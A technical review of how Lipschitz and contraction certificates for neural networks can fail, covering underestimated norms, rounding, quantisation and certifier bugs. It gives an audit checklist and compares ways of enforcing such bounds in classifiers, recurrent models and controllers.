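### Norms that come out too low

Power iteration approaches a spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes a network look safer than it is. For example, $W=\mathrm{diag}(1.1,\,1)$ has norm 1.1, but power iteration started from the vector $(0.1,\,1)$ gives a first estimate of about 1.001. In 100 dimensions, a random starting vector typically has only about a tenth of its length in the most stretched direction, as this one does.

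| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.001 | 1.487 |
| 1 | 1.002 | 1.253 |
| 3 | 1.003 | 1.114 |
| 5 | 1.007 | 1.100 |

A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.001 would stop after one round. For ten such layers, it would report a product bound of 1.02 instead of 2.59.

Gram iteration never underestimates the spectral norm of a matrix $M$, so any error is on the safe side. Each round replaces the matrix $M$ by $M^\top M$, which squares its spectral norm. After $n$ rounds, the program computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is at least as large as the spectral norm, and takes the square root $n$ times to undo the squaring.

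Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, certified 95.74% of MNIST test images using upper bounds on the norms. The earlier program of Leino and colleagues, which uses power iteration, certified 95.76% on the same network, so the safer method certified only 0.02 percentage points fewer. A bound from power iteration without an error margin should be recomputed using upper bounds on the norms.

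### Estimates presented as bounds

Sampling can only give a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a function has slope 10 on 0.1% of its inputs and slope 1 elsewhere. A test at 1,000 random inputs misses the steep part 37% of the time and then gives an estimate of 1. Doubling that estimate for safety gives 2, which is still well below 10. The constants in Scrivens's experiments with language models were also estimates, and watching two copies of a recurrent model converge likewise tests only the sampled trajectories.

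If a guarantee is described as "empirical" or as holding "with high probability", there is reason to ask for the inequality that covers untested inputs. Searching for steep slopes is still worthwhile, because finding one above the claimed bound disproves the claim.

### The wrong norm or the wrong units

For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a certified radius of 0.3 in Euclidean length covers a change of up to $0.3/\sqrt{784}=0.0107$ in every pixel at once, which is less than three of the 255 brightness steps. Quoting 0.3 as the limit per pixel would overstate the guarantee by a factor of 28.

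Preprocessing causes a similar mistake. If a program divides pixel values by 0.25 before passing them to a 1-Lipschitz network, the whole system's constant is 4. For contraction, a factor measured in a weighted norm gives a bound on ordinary distance only when combined with the constant that converts between the two.

A claim should state the input norm, the output norm and the units. A quick test is to apply the largest perturbation the claim appears to permit, in the direction that reduces the margin most.

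### Certificates that cover only some inputs

The function $x^2$ has Lipschitz constant 2 for $|x|\le1$, but its slope at $x=3$ is 6. A local bound like this can certify one prediction if it holds throughout the ball around that input.

A contraction guarantee on a region also requires a proof that the state stays there. The update $x^+=x^2+u$ contracts with factor 0.8 for $|x|\le0.4$. But with a constant input $u=0.3$, a state that starts at 0 moves to 0.3, 0.39 and 0.45, leaving the region, and then grows without limit. Inputs between −0.4 and 0.24 keep the state inside the region.

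The auditor should compare the certified region with the inputs the system will receive. Some guarantees have further conditions, such as a maximum step size for the contracting GRU.

### Weights that changed after the proof

A certificate applies only to the weights that were checked, and quantisation changes those weights. An orthogonal 512 × 512 layer has norm 1 and entries of typical size 0.044. An 8-bit grid from −0.2 to 0.2 has steps of about 0.0016, so rounding moves each entry by at most 0.0008. In the worst case, this raises the layer's norm by $0.0008\times512=0.41$. If the rounding errors behave like independent noise, the norm rises by about 1.5%, which raises the bound for ten layers by 16%.

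Rounding activations to a grid is a step function, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. An arbitrarily small change in the input can move the output by a whole step.

Merging two networks by averaging their weights can lose a guarantee that both satisfy, depending on the certificate. Averaging preserves a shared cap on each layer's spectral norm, because the matrices that satisfy the cap form a convex set, but it may not preserve a bound certified with LipSDP. If the architecture guarantees the bound by construction, an engineer can average the free parameters instead and compute new weights from them.

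Fine-tuning also preserves the guarantee when it changes only the free parameters. Adding a correction directly to the finished weights bypasses the construction that enforces the bound. If each of 20 layers has norm 1 and receives a correction of norm 0.05, the product bound can rise from 1 to 2.65.

A cryptographic hash of the weights, stored with the certificate, can be compared with the hash of the deployed weights to detect any change. If the hashes differ, the deployed weights have to be certified again.

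### Rounding in the deployed network

Most certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round nearly every result. Murray (2026) asked whether Lipschitz bounds are loose enough to cover the rounding errors in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He tested the certifier of Tobler and colleagues on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The guarantee doesn't always hold in the trained network. Murray collected 30 false certificates for each 32-bit network. In each case, a certified input had a neighbour within the certified radius that the running network classified differently. But the radii were between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, his search found no false certificate for a real test image.

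Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and a bias in the output layer to cancel it. Accuracy stayed at 98.33%. Biases don't affect the Lipschitz bound, so the certifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of the certified images, he found another image within the radius of 0.3 that the network classified differently. Biases of three million on Fashion MNIST produced 204 false certificates, and biases of four million on CIFAR-10 produced 370.

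Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to a million and then subtracting a million gives 0. A small margin can disappear in the same way.

Murray's corrected condition subtracts two error terms from the margin. For each competing class, it requires

$$\hat m(x)-L\varepsilon-E_{\text{centre}}-E_{\text{ball}}>0.$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is the computed margin, $\varepsilon$ is the radius and $L$ bounds how fast the exact margin can change. The exact margin at $x$ is at least $\hat m(x)-E_{\text{centre}}$. Moving to another input in the ball lowers the exact margin by at most $L\varepsilon$, and the computed margin at that input is at most $E_{\text{ball}}$ below the exact one.

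The error terms build up layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly $\|W\|$ and adds new error of about

$$(n+1)\,u\,\big\|\,|W|\,\big\|\,r,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer, $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights, $r$ bounds the length of the layer's input, and $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. Large biases increase $r$, so Murray's certifier passed nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii. A second condition rules out overflow: at every layer, neither a single product nor the whole sum, including its bias and rounding error, may exceed the largest number the format can hold.

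The table shows how much this reduces certified accuracy. The last column gives the results when part of the error is measured using a 64-bit run of the same network rather than assumed to be the worst case.

| Data set | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding covered | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
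| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most certificates because its input vectors are 207 times as long as the radius. A letter-recognition network with the same architecture has a ratio of 35 and loses only about one percentage point of its certificates.

The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. It covers only fully connected networks whose activations act on one neuron at a time and introduce no rounding error, such as ReLU. This excludes tanh, which rounds. As stated, the method also excludes MaxMin, which acts on pairs of neurons, but MaxMin doesn't round and an extension looks straightforward.

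Rounding error is a minor concern for an ordinary 32-bit network from a trusted source, but a serious one if the network uses low precision or an attacker could have chosen its weights. Very large biases or intermediate values are a warning sign. An easy first test is to run the network in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and compare the margins.

The certifier's arithmetic also introduces rounding error. Tobler and colleagues avoid this with exact fractions, but computing the norms for CIFAR-10 this way takes tens of hours. Murray runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, adds a bound on its rounding error, and finishes in 19.5 seconds. Semidefinite solvers satisfy an LMI only up to a tolerance, so a checker should subtract a small multiple of the identity, larger than the numerical error, from the certificate matrix and then factorise the result.

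### Bugs in the certifier and the layers

Tobler and colleagues also found two bugs in the certifier published by Leino and colleagues. To exploit the first, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubled those in the next. This leaves the function and its product bound essentially unchanged, but a faulty normalisation step made the program compute far too small a bound. The program reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius changed the network's answer for 8,682 of the certified images.

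The second bug made the program certify, at every radius, any input whose class scores were all equal, even though such an input has zero margin.

Simple tests detect both. Scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor should leave the product bound unchanged, and a vector of equal scores should never pass.

Layer code can be wrong even when the certifier works correctly. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong padding, wrong masks, confusion between training and evaluation mode, and errors in exporting a model to another format. With any of these, the certificate can be valid but apply to a different network from the one deployed. An engineer should run the original and exported networks on the same inputs, compare their outputs, and certify the exported one. For a constrained architecture, the independent check on random parameters that would have exposed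 the LDLT error should also include very large values.

### What an auditor has to trust

The guarantee from a gate depends on its certifier, its starting weights and its rollback. During training, the gate accepts proposals close to the limit when the certifier underestimates their norms, so small errors accumulate in the accepted weights.

The guarantee from a constrained architecture depends on the theorem about its map and on the code that implements that map. Training can push the free parameters to extreme values, where a matrix inverse loses accuracy.

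Certifying the final weights separately removes most of these dependencies. A gate can save the multipliers from its last proof. A sandwich network already contains its multipliers, and a REN's parameters give both $P$ and $\Lambda$. A short program can then check the LMI with these values, so the auditor no longer has to trust the training code, the rollback or the map. The separate check has to use a certificate at least as strong as the original, because a weaker one, such as the product of layer norms, would reject many valid sandwich networks.

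Machine-checked proofs reduce what the auditor must trust in the checker itself.

| Work | What the proofs cover | What remains to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Tobler and colleagues | certifier code, written in the Dafny verification language | exact arithmetic in the network, a few standard facts about norms |
| Murray | theory of the corrected condition, in the Rocq proof assistant | the Python certifier, standard facts about norms |
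| George and colleagues | meaning of the network and checks on outside certificates, in the Lean proof assistant | graphics-card code and other outside software |

George and colleagues' TorchLean system uses one definition of the network to run it, differentiate it and check bounds. An outside solver may propose a certificate, but Lean checks it against that definition.

Murray's false certificates came from a formally verified program. The proof was correct, but it assumed exact arithmetic, which the running network didn't use. An auditor should read the assumptions of a machine-checked theorem as carefully as its conclusion.

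### Planting violations

Another way to test a gate is to give it updates known to break the limit. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, did this for a system that adjusts the internal states of a deployed graph neural network. The system certifies output probabilities, not Lipschitz constants. With their settings, every class must keep at least 37% of the probability the original network gave it. If a separate checker can't prove this, the system returns the original network's output.

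The checker rejected all 10,000 planted violations, some of which exceeded the limit by as little as $10^{-7}$. If these were a random sample of their kind, the checker's miss rate for that kind is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The test does not bound the miss rate for other kinds of violation.

In another test, the provisional bounding factors, which guide the choice of update, were set 30% too low. This led to 214 violations. The checker, which recomputes the factors itself, caught all of them. A checker that reused the low factors could have missed them. With outward rounding switched off, 3 of 2,048 certificates fell below the true cost, by at most $10^{-6}$.

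An engineer can also test a Lipschitz gate on networks built to violate the bound $L$. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the engineer can choose biases that switch every neuron on for some range of inputs, where the Jacobian is then exactly $W_1W_0$. Scaling $W_1$ until this matrix has norm $L(1+\delta)$ breaks the bound, so the gate should reject the network. The tests should use values of $\delta$ from 0.1 down to $10^{-7}$ and rescale neurons to disguise the violation. For a contraction gate, the engineer can choose $W$ with an eigenvalue of magnitude greater than 1 and again switch every neuron on, since the resulting update does not contract in any norm.

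The planted weights should enter the training loop in place of a real proposed update. After the gate rejects them, the network's weights, optimiser memory and running averages should match the snapshot bit for bit. The test should also include some networks that comfortably satisfy the limit, because a gate that rejects everything would catch every violation.

### A short audit list

1. Write down the claimed bound, both norms, the units, the permitted inputs and, for contraction, the rate, the conversion constant and the step size.
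2. Check that the hash of the deployed weights matches the certified ones, after any quantisation, merging or fine-tuning.
3. Find the proof behind every constant, and treat sampled values as lower bounds.
4. Recompute the norms from above, or test the saved LMI certificate, with a separate program.
5. Check that the certificate covers the arithmetic the deployed network uses.
6. Compare the exported network with the original on the same inputs.
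7. Search for a slope or a pair of trajectories that breaks the claim.
8. Plant violations in a gate, or try extreme free parameters in a construction.

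## Where each approach has been preferred

Where a construction exists, researchers have mostly used it. Checking is more common when the property depends on something outside the network, such as a machine that the network controls. Five questions settle most choices:

1. Does the property concern the network alone, or the network together with something else?
2. Does a parameterisation of the needed certificate exist?
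3. May the architecture change?
4. How long does one check take?
5. How many updates will there be?

At 28 seconds per LipSDP check, checking 50 updates takes 23 minutes and checking 100,000 takes 32 days. Computing layer norms is so fast that the number of updates hardly matters, and the program can then repair a violation instead of rejecting the update. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses this method for a network that imitates a controller. After every optimiser step, the program rescales the weights to keep the product of layer norms within the limit. An optional penalty makes the rescaling smaller and less frequent.

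### A classifier or critic trained from scratch

The leading certified classifiers build the Lipschitz bound into their layers or, in LipNeXt's case, into the update rule. They do so because the bound depends only on the network, the usual layers have known maps from unconstrained parameters to weights that satisfy it, and a check would have to be repeated over many thousands of training updates.

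Wang and Manchester say they moved away from projections and barriers for computational reasons. Training with either method on the semidefinite certificate reached a bottleneck at about 1,000 neurons. Pauli and colleagues chose a direct parameterisation for LipKernel to avoid both techniques, which Pauli had used in two earlier papers.

The same reasoning applies to critics, though the choice of construction matters. In the earlier comparison, orthogonal weights gave a much better distance estimate than spectral normalisation.

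Projection is still reasonable when an engineer wants to keep a standard architecture and needs only a loose bound, as in Gouk and colleagues' experiments on overfitting.

### A recurrent model of a physical system

Contraction also depends only on the model, and recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) map unconstrained parameters onto every REN that satisfies a strong contraction certificate. Revay and colleagues could therefore train with an ordinary optimiser instead of the barrier and line search in their earlier method. *R2DN* keeps that advantage for larger models.

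Constraining the architecture can also generate random contracting models, because any values of the free parameters give a contracting model. With a check, one would have to draw random weights until some passed. Revay and colleagues suggest using the constrained architecture for echo state networks, which keep a random recurrent part fixed and train only the output layer.

A REN is less suitable if the model must keep physical parameters such as a mass or a spring constant, since a REN's weights don't correspond to them. If the physical equations have no parameterization that guarantees the constraint, the engineer has to check the fitted model instead.

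### A controller whose contraction depends on the plant

Suppose a controller $u=-kx$ acts on a machine or process, called the plant, with dynamics $\dot x=2x+u$. Together they give $\dot x=(2-k)x$, which contracts only if $k>2$. A controller with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot meet this condition, so bounding the network alone does not remove the need for a proof about the whole loop.

For this plant, $k=2+e^t$ would enforce contraction by construction. Nonlinear plants with several states rarely allow such a simple formula. The usual approach is to train a controller together with a contraction metric $M(x)$, and to prove that

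$$A(x)=M J+J^\top M+\dot M+2cM\preceq0$$

throughout a region of states. Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the controlled system, $\dot M$ is the rate at which the metric changes along a trajectory, and $c$ is the contraction rate.

**Dividing the region into boxes.** Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, proves the inequality one box of states at a time:

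1. Use interval arithmetic to bound the controller, the metric and their derivatives over the box. This gives a lower and an upper limit for every entry of $A(x)$.
2. Build one matrix $G$ from these limits. Each diagonal entry is the upper limit, and each off-diagonal entry is the largest possible absolute value.
3. Compute the largest eigenvalue of $G$. If it is at most 0, the inequality holds everywhere in the box, because $v^\top A(x)v\le|v|^\top G|v|$ for every vector $v$.

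The training loss adds up the positive eigenvalues of $G$ over all the boxes, so zero loss certifies every box. Using 256 boxes, Davydov trained a controller for an inverted pendulum, starting from a tiny region and enlarging it whenever the loss reached zero. After 20,000 epochs, the certified region covered angles up to 160° from upright and angular speeds up to 5.33 radians per second.

Davydov sets $c=0$ in the derivation for simplicity, which by itself proves only that distances don't grow. A positive contraction rate follows if every eigenvalue of every $G$ is strictly negative, or if the program includes a positive $c$ in the test.

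Replacing off-diagonal entries with their absolute values also causes false rejections in larger systems. The 3 × 3 matrix whose entries are all −1 has eigenvalues −3, 0 and 0, so it satisfies the inequality. But its $G$ has +1 off the diagonal and a largest eigenvalue of 1, so the matrix fails the test. For the 10 × 10 version, the largest eigenvalue of $G$ is 8. The replacement causes no false rejections in systems with two states, such as the pendulum.

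*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) makes two changes that allow the approach to handle a ten-state quadrotor model.

The first reduces the error in the interval bounds. Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as independent, so it bounds $x-x$ by −1 and 1 when $x$ is between 0 and 1. A formula that repeats variables less often gives tighter bounds. Harapanahalli and colleagues write $M=\Theta^\top\Theta+aI$ and bound a matrix whose symmetric part is $\tfrac12A(x)$, without adding the transpose first. In their one-dimensional example, this tightens the range for $A$ from between −5.75 and 1.5, which is too loose to prove the inequality, to between −5 and 0, which proves it.

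The second change replaces $G$ with an exact test. An interval matrix with $n^2$ uncertain entries has $2^{n^2}$ corners, or more than $10^{30}$ for $n=10$. For a given vector $v$, the signs of its entries determine which corner makes $v^\top Av$ largest, so checking one corner for each sign pattern is enough. That leaves $2^{10}=1{,}024$ eigenvalue problems, which a graphics card solves in parallel. With 30 states, each box would require about a billion, so the test suits systems of moderate size.

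Training again enlarges the region each time the loss reaches zero. The program divides only the roll and pitch angles, which gives 100 boxes. On a desktop graphics card, 10,479 steps took 644 seconds, including 62 seconds of compilation. Each step took about 0.06 seconds, including the certificate. The final region covers positions up to 10 metres from the centre and speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5°.

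Harapanahalli and colleagues call the result "certified by construction", but the proof covers only weights with zero loss. Before training reaches that point, most updates produce weights with no proof for the region being trained. A check on every update would reject these updates, but this method keeps them and uses the gradient of the certificate to improve the weights. Part of the design holds for every parameter value, because $\Theta^\top\Theta+aI$ is always positive definite.

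The learned policy $\pi$ can also follow any reference trajectory that the model can fly. If $x'$ and $u'$ are the reference state and input, the controller is

$$u=\pi(x)-\pi(x')+u'.$$

This needs only two evaluations of the network, whereas some earlier methods had to search for a shortest path under the metric during flight.

The formal guarantee is more limited than the size of the region suggests. The metric's eigenvalues lie between 1 and 50, so converting to ordinary distance introduces a factor of up to $\sqrt{50}\approx7.1$. With $c=0.1$, the guarantee doesn't ensure any reduction in ordinary distance until almost 20 seconds have passed. It also requires the trajectories to stay inside the region with some margin. For hovering at the centre, the simplest sufficient condition in the paper covers starting errors up to 0.056 in the combined state, equivalent to about 6 centimetres of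 position error or 3° of roll error alone. A more exact calculation might allow larger errors.

In simulation, the controller did much better than this. Quadrotors that started at points throughout the region converged to the reference, including some that left the region on the way. No box of positions and velocities can keep every trajectory inside, because a quadrotor at the edge may already be moving outward. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave proofs that trajectories stay in the region, and limits on the control inputs, to future work.

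*Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a slower proof with fewer gaps. It first proves that trajectories cannot leave a region, then checks contraction inside it. It compares pairs of nearby states instead of using a Jacobian, so the controller can contain ReLUs. The verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound.

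All four of Li and colleagues' systems have only two states. Verification took between 62 and 290 seconds for the three systems without a neural controller, and 5.8 hours for a pendulum with one. At 5.8 hours per check, checking 10,479 updates would take almost seven years. Li and colleagues therefore train the metric on counterexamples from a fast search and run the verifier at the end.

Learning the metrics was worth the effort because they certified 89% to 100% of the region of attraction found beforehand, whereas a constant weighting certified at most 34% and failed completely on the pendulum.

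*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. It uses spectral normalisation to limit the Lipschitz constants of the policy and metric networks by design, but encourages contraction only through a penalty at states visited in simulation.

A theorem is supposed to extend contraction to every state in the region explored during training. It assumes smooth dynamics, known bounds on the plant and sensors, and trajectories that stay in that region. Smoothness is doubtful for a legged robot because contact forces change abruptly when a foot lands.

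The published proof also contains a sign error. Under the theorem, a system contracts if the total size of several terms that could make trajectories separate, minus the desired contraction rate $\alpha$, is negative. But the inequality to be proved contains $+\alpha$, because a faster rate is harder to achieve.

The system $\dot x=x-x^3$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, with no controller and the ordinary distance as the metric, is a counterexample. Its trajectories never leave this interval. The terms add up to 4, so choosing $\alpha=5$ gives −1 and the theorem would imply contraction, but trajectories that start at 0.1 and −0.1 separate towards 1 and −1. With the correct sign, the bound is a sum of non-negative terms plus a positive $\alpha$, so it is never negative and can't prove contraction for any system. Fixing the theorem would require the signed slope of the controlled system, as in the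 one-sided Lipschitz constant, because taking absolute values removes any stabilising effect from the bound.

In the experiments, a four-legged robot had to hold a handstand on a moving platform without leaving a circle of radius 0.8 metres. The paper's text gives average failure rates of 10% for ContractionPPO and 89% for ordinary PPO, while its table gives 0% and 99% over 2,500 episodes. Both pairs show a large improvement, despite the discrepancy. The robot also stayed in the circle in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, which it had not encountered in training. The contraction penalty therefore appears useful for training, but these results don't prove contraction.

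### A trained network that receives occasional updates

Some networks already in service receive new weights a few times a year, perhaps from another team or a supplier. The engineer cannot control how those weights were trained but can run a certifier on them. With so few updates, there is time to use a slow and accurate certifier. A weekly ECLipsE check of the earlier digit classifier, at nearly five minutes each, would take about four hours a year.

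Ordinary training often produces a large bound, such as 597 for the unconstrained MNIST classifier in the barrier experiments, and a gate set to that level only keeps the bound from rising. To lower it, the engineer could project the layers, as Gouk and colleagues do, and then retrain to recover accuracy.

If an update fails the check, a program can try weights between the old and new ones and keep the largest change that passes. The partial update then needs its own accuracy test. Certified regions of weights can reduce the number of checks, but this saves little when there are only a handful of updates.

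An engineer who does control the fine-tuning may not need a gate. Because the sandwich map is complete for LipSDP, the engineer can convert a feedforward network that passes LipSDP to free parameters without changing its function, fine-tune it, and export it as ordinary weights. This doesn't work for a network that fails LipSDP or has layers the map doesn't cover.

Published experiments on this situation are hard to find, so these recommendations rest on the costs and theorems above.

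### Direct comparisons

No published study appears to compare a rejection gate, projection and a parameterisation on the same task, with the same certificate, and report accuracy and time for all three. The available comparisons cover only parts of the question.

Pauli, Funcke and colleagues found in earlier experiments that projection matched the accuracy of a barrier method that checks every step, but took several times as long. They didn't test a parameterisation.

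*Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022) compares projection with parameterisation for piecewise-linear activation functions. Exact projection onto the permitted slopes requires solving a quadratic program for every activation function after every training step. A faster approximate projection was still inefficient when applied after each step. The final method instead builds the approximate projection into the network, so the optimiser updates unconstrained coefficients and the gradient passes through the projection. This adds negligible computation compared with constraining the linear layers.

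*Homogeneous Linear Inequality Constraints for Neural Network Activations* (2019) reports lower error from training without the constraint and projecting the outputs afterwards than from building the constraint into the architecture. Projecting afterwards came within 1% of the best possible error, while the constrained architecture came within 9% and varied more between runs. The task was to learn a projection, which favours the first method. The constraints were also linear limits on the network's outputs. A Lipschitz bound can't be enforced by correcting each output separately, because it relates the outputs at different inputs. But the result does show that building a constraint into the architecture, so that the optimiser doesn't have to handle it, doesn't always make training easier.

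A fair test could use LipSDP for both approaches, with a sandwich network to constrain the architecture and a Cholesky check on every update. It would give each method the same training time and record the fraction of updates that pass the check.

### Arguments for each method

Checking needs only the finished weights, so it works with any optimiser and with weights from any source. It also adapts easily to new properties, whereas constraining the architecture requires a new theorem for each one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that stability, safety and contraction can all be written as inequalities over a region, so one verifier can handle them with small changes to the code. However, rejecting an update gives the optimiser no direction for improvement. The quadrotor method avoids this problem by following the certificate's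 gradient, but that requires a certificate that is fast to compute and differentiable.

When the architecture is constrained, no update has to be rejected and one proof covers all of training. Critics can object that suitable parameterizations exist only for some certificates, and that one wrong theorem affects every network built on it, as the LDLT error showed. Checking the final network independently addresses the second objection and requires computing only one certificate, but the first has no general answer.

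Projection keeps the ordinary architecture and the useful part of most updates. But it is fast only for simple certificates, such as a cap on each layer's norm, and these can exclude good networks.

| Situation | Preferred method | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier or critic trained from scratch | Constrained layers | Many updates, and maps exist for common layers |
| Standard architecture with a loose limit | Projection of layer norms | Fast, and leaves the architecture unchanged |
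| Recurrent model of a physical system | Contracting parameterisation, such as a REN | Complete map, ordinary optimiser |
| Controller for a known plant with about ten states | Certificate in the loss, proof at checkpoints | Contraction depends on the plant |
| Robot with contacts or many more states | Contraction penalty and extensive testing | No practical proof yet, so no guarantee |
| Trained network with rare updates | Gate with an accurate certifier | Few checks, and works on finished weights |
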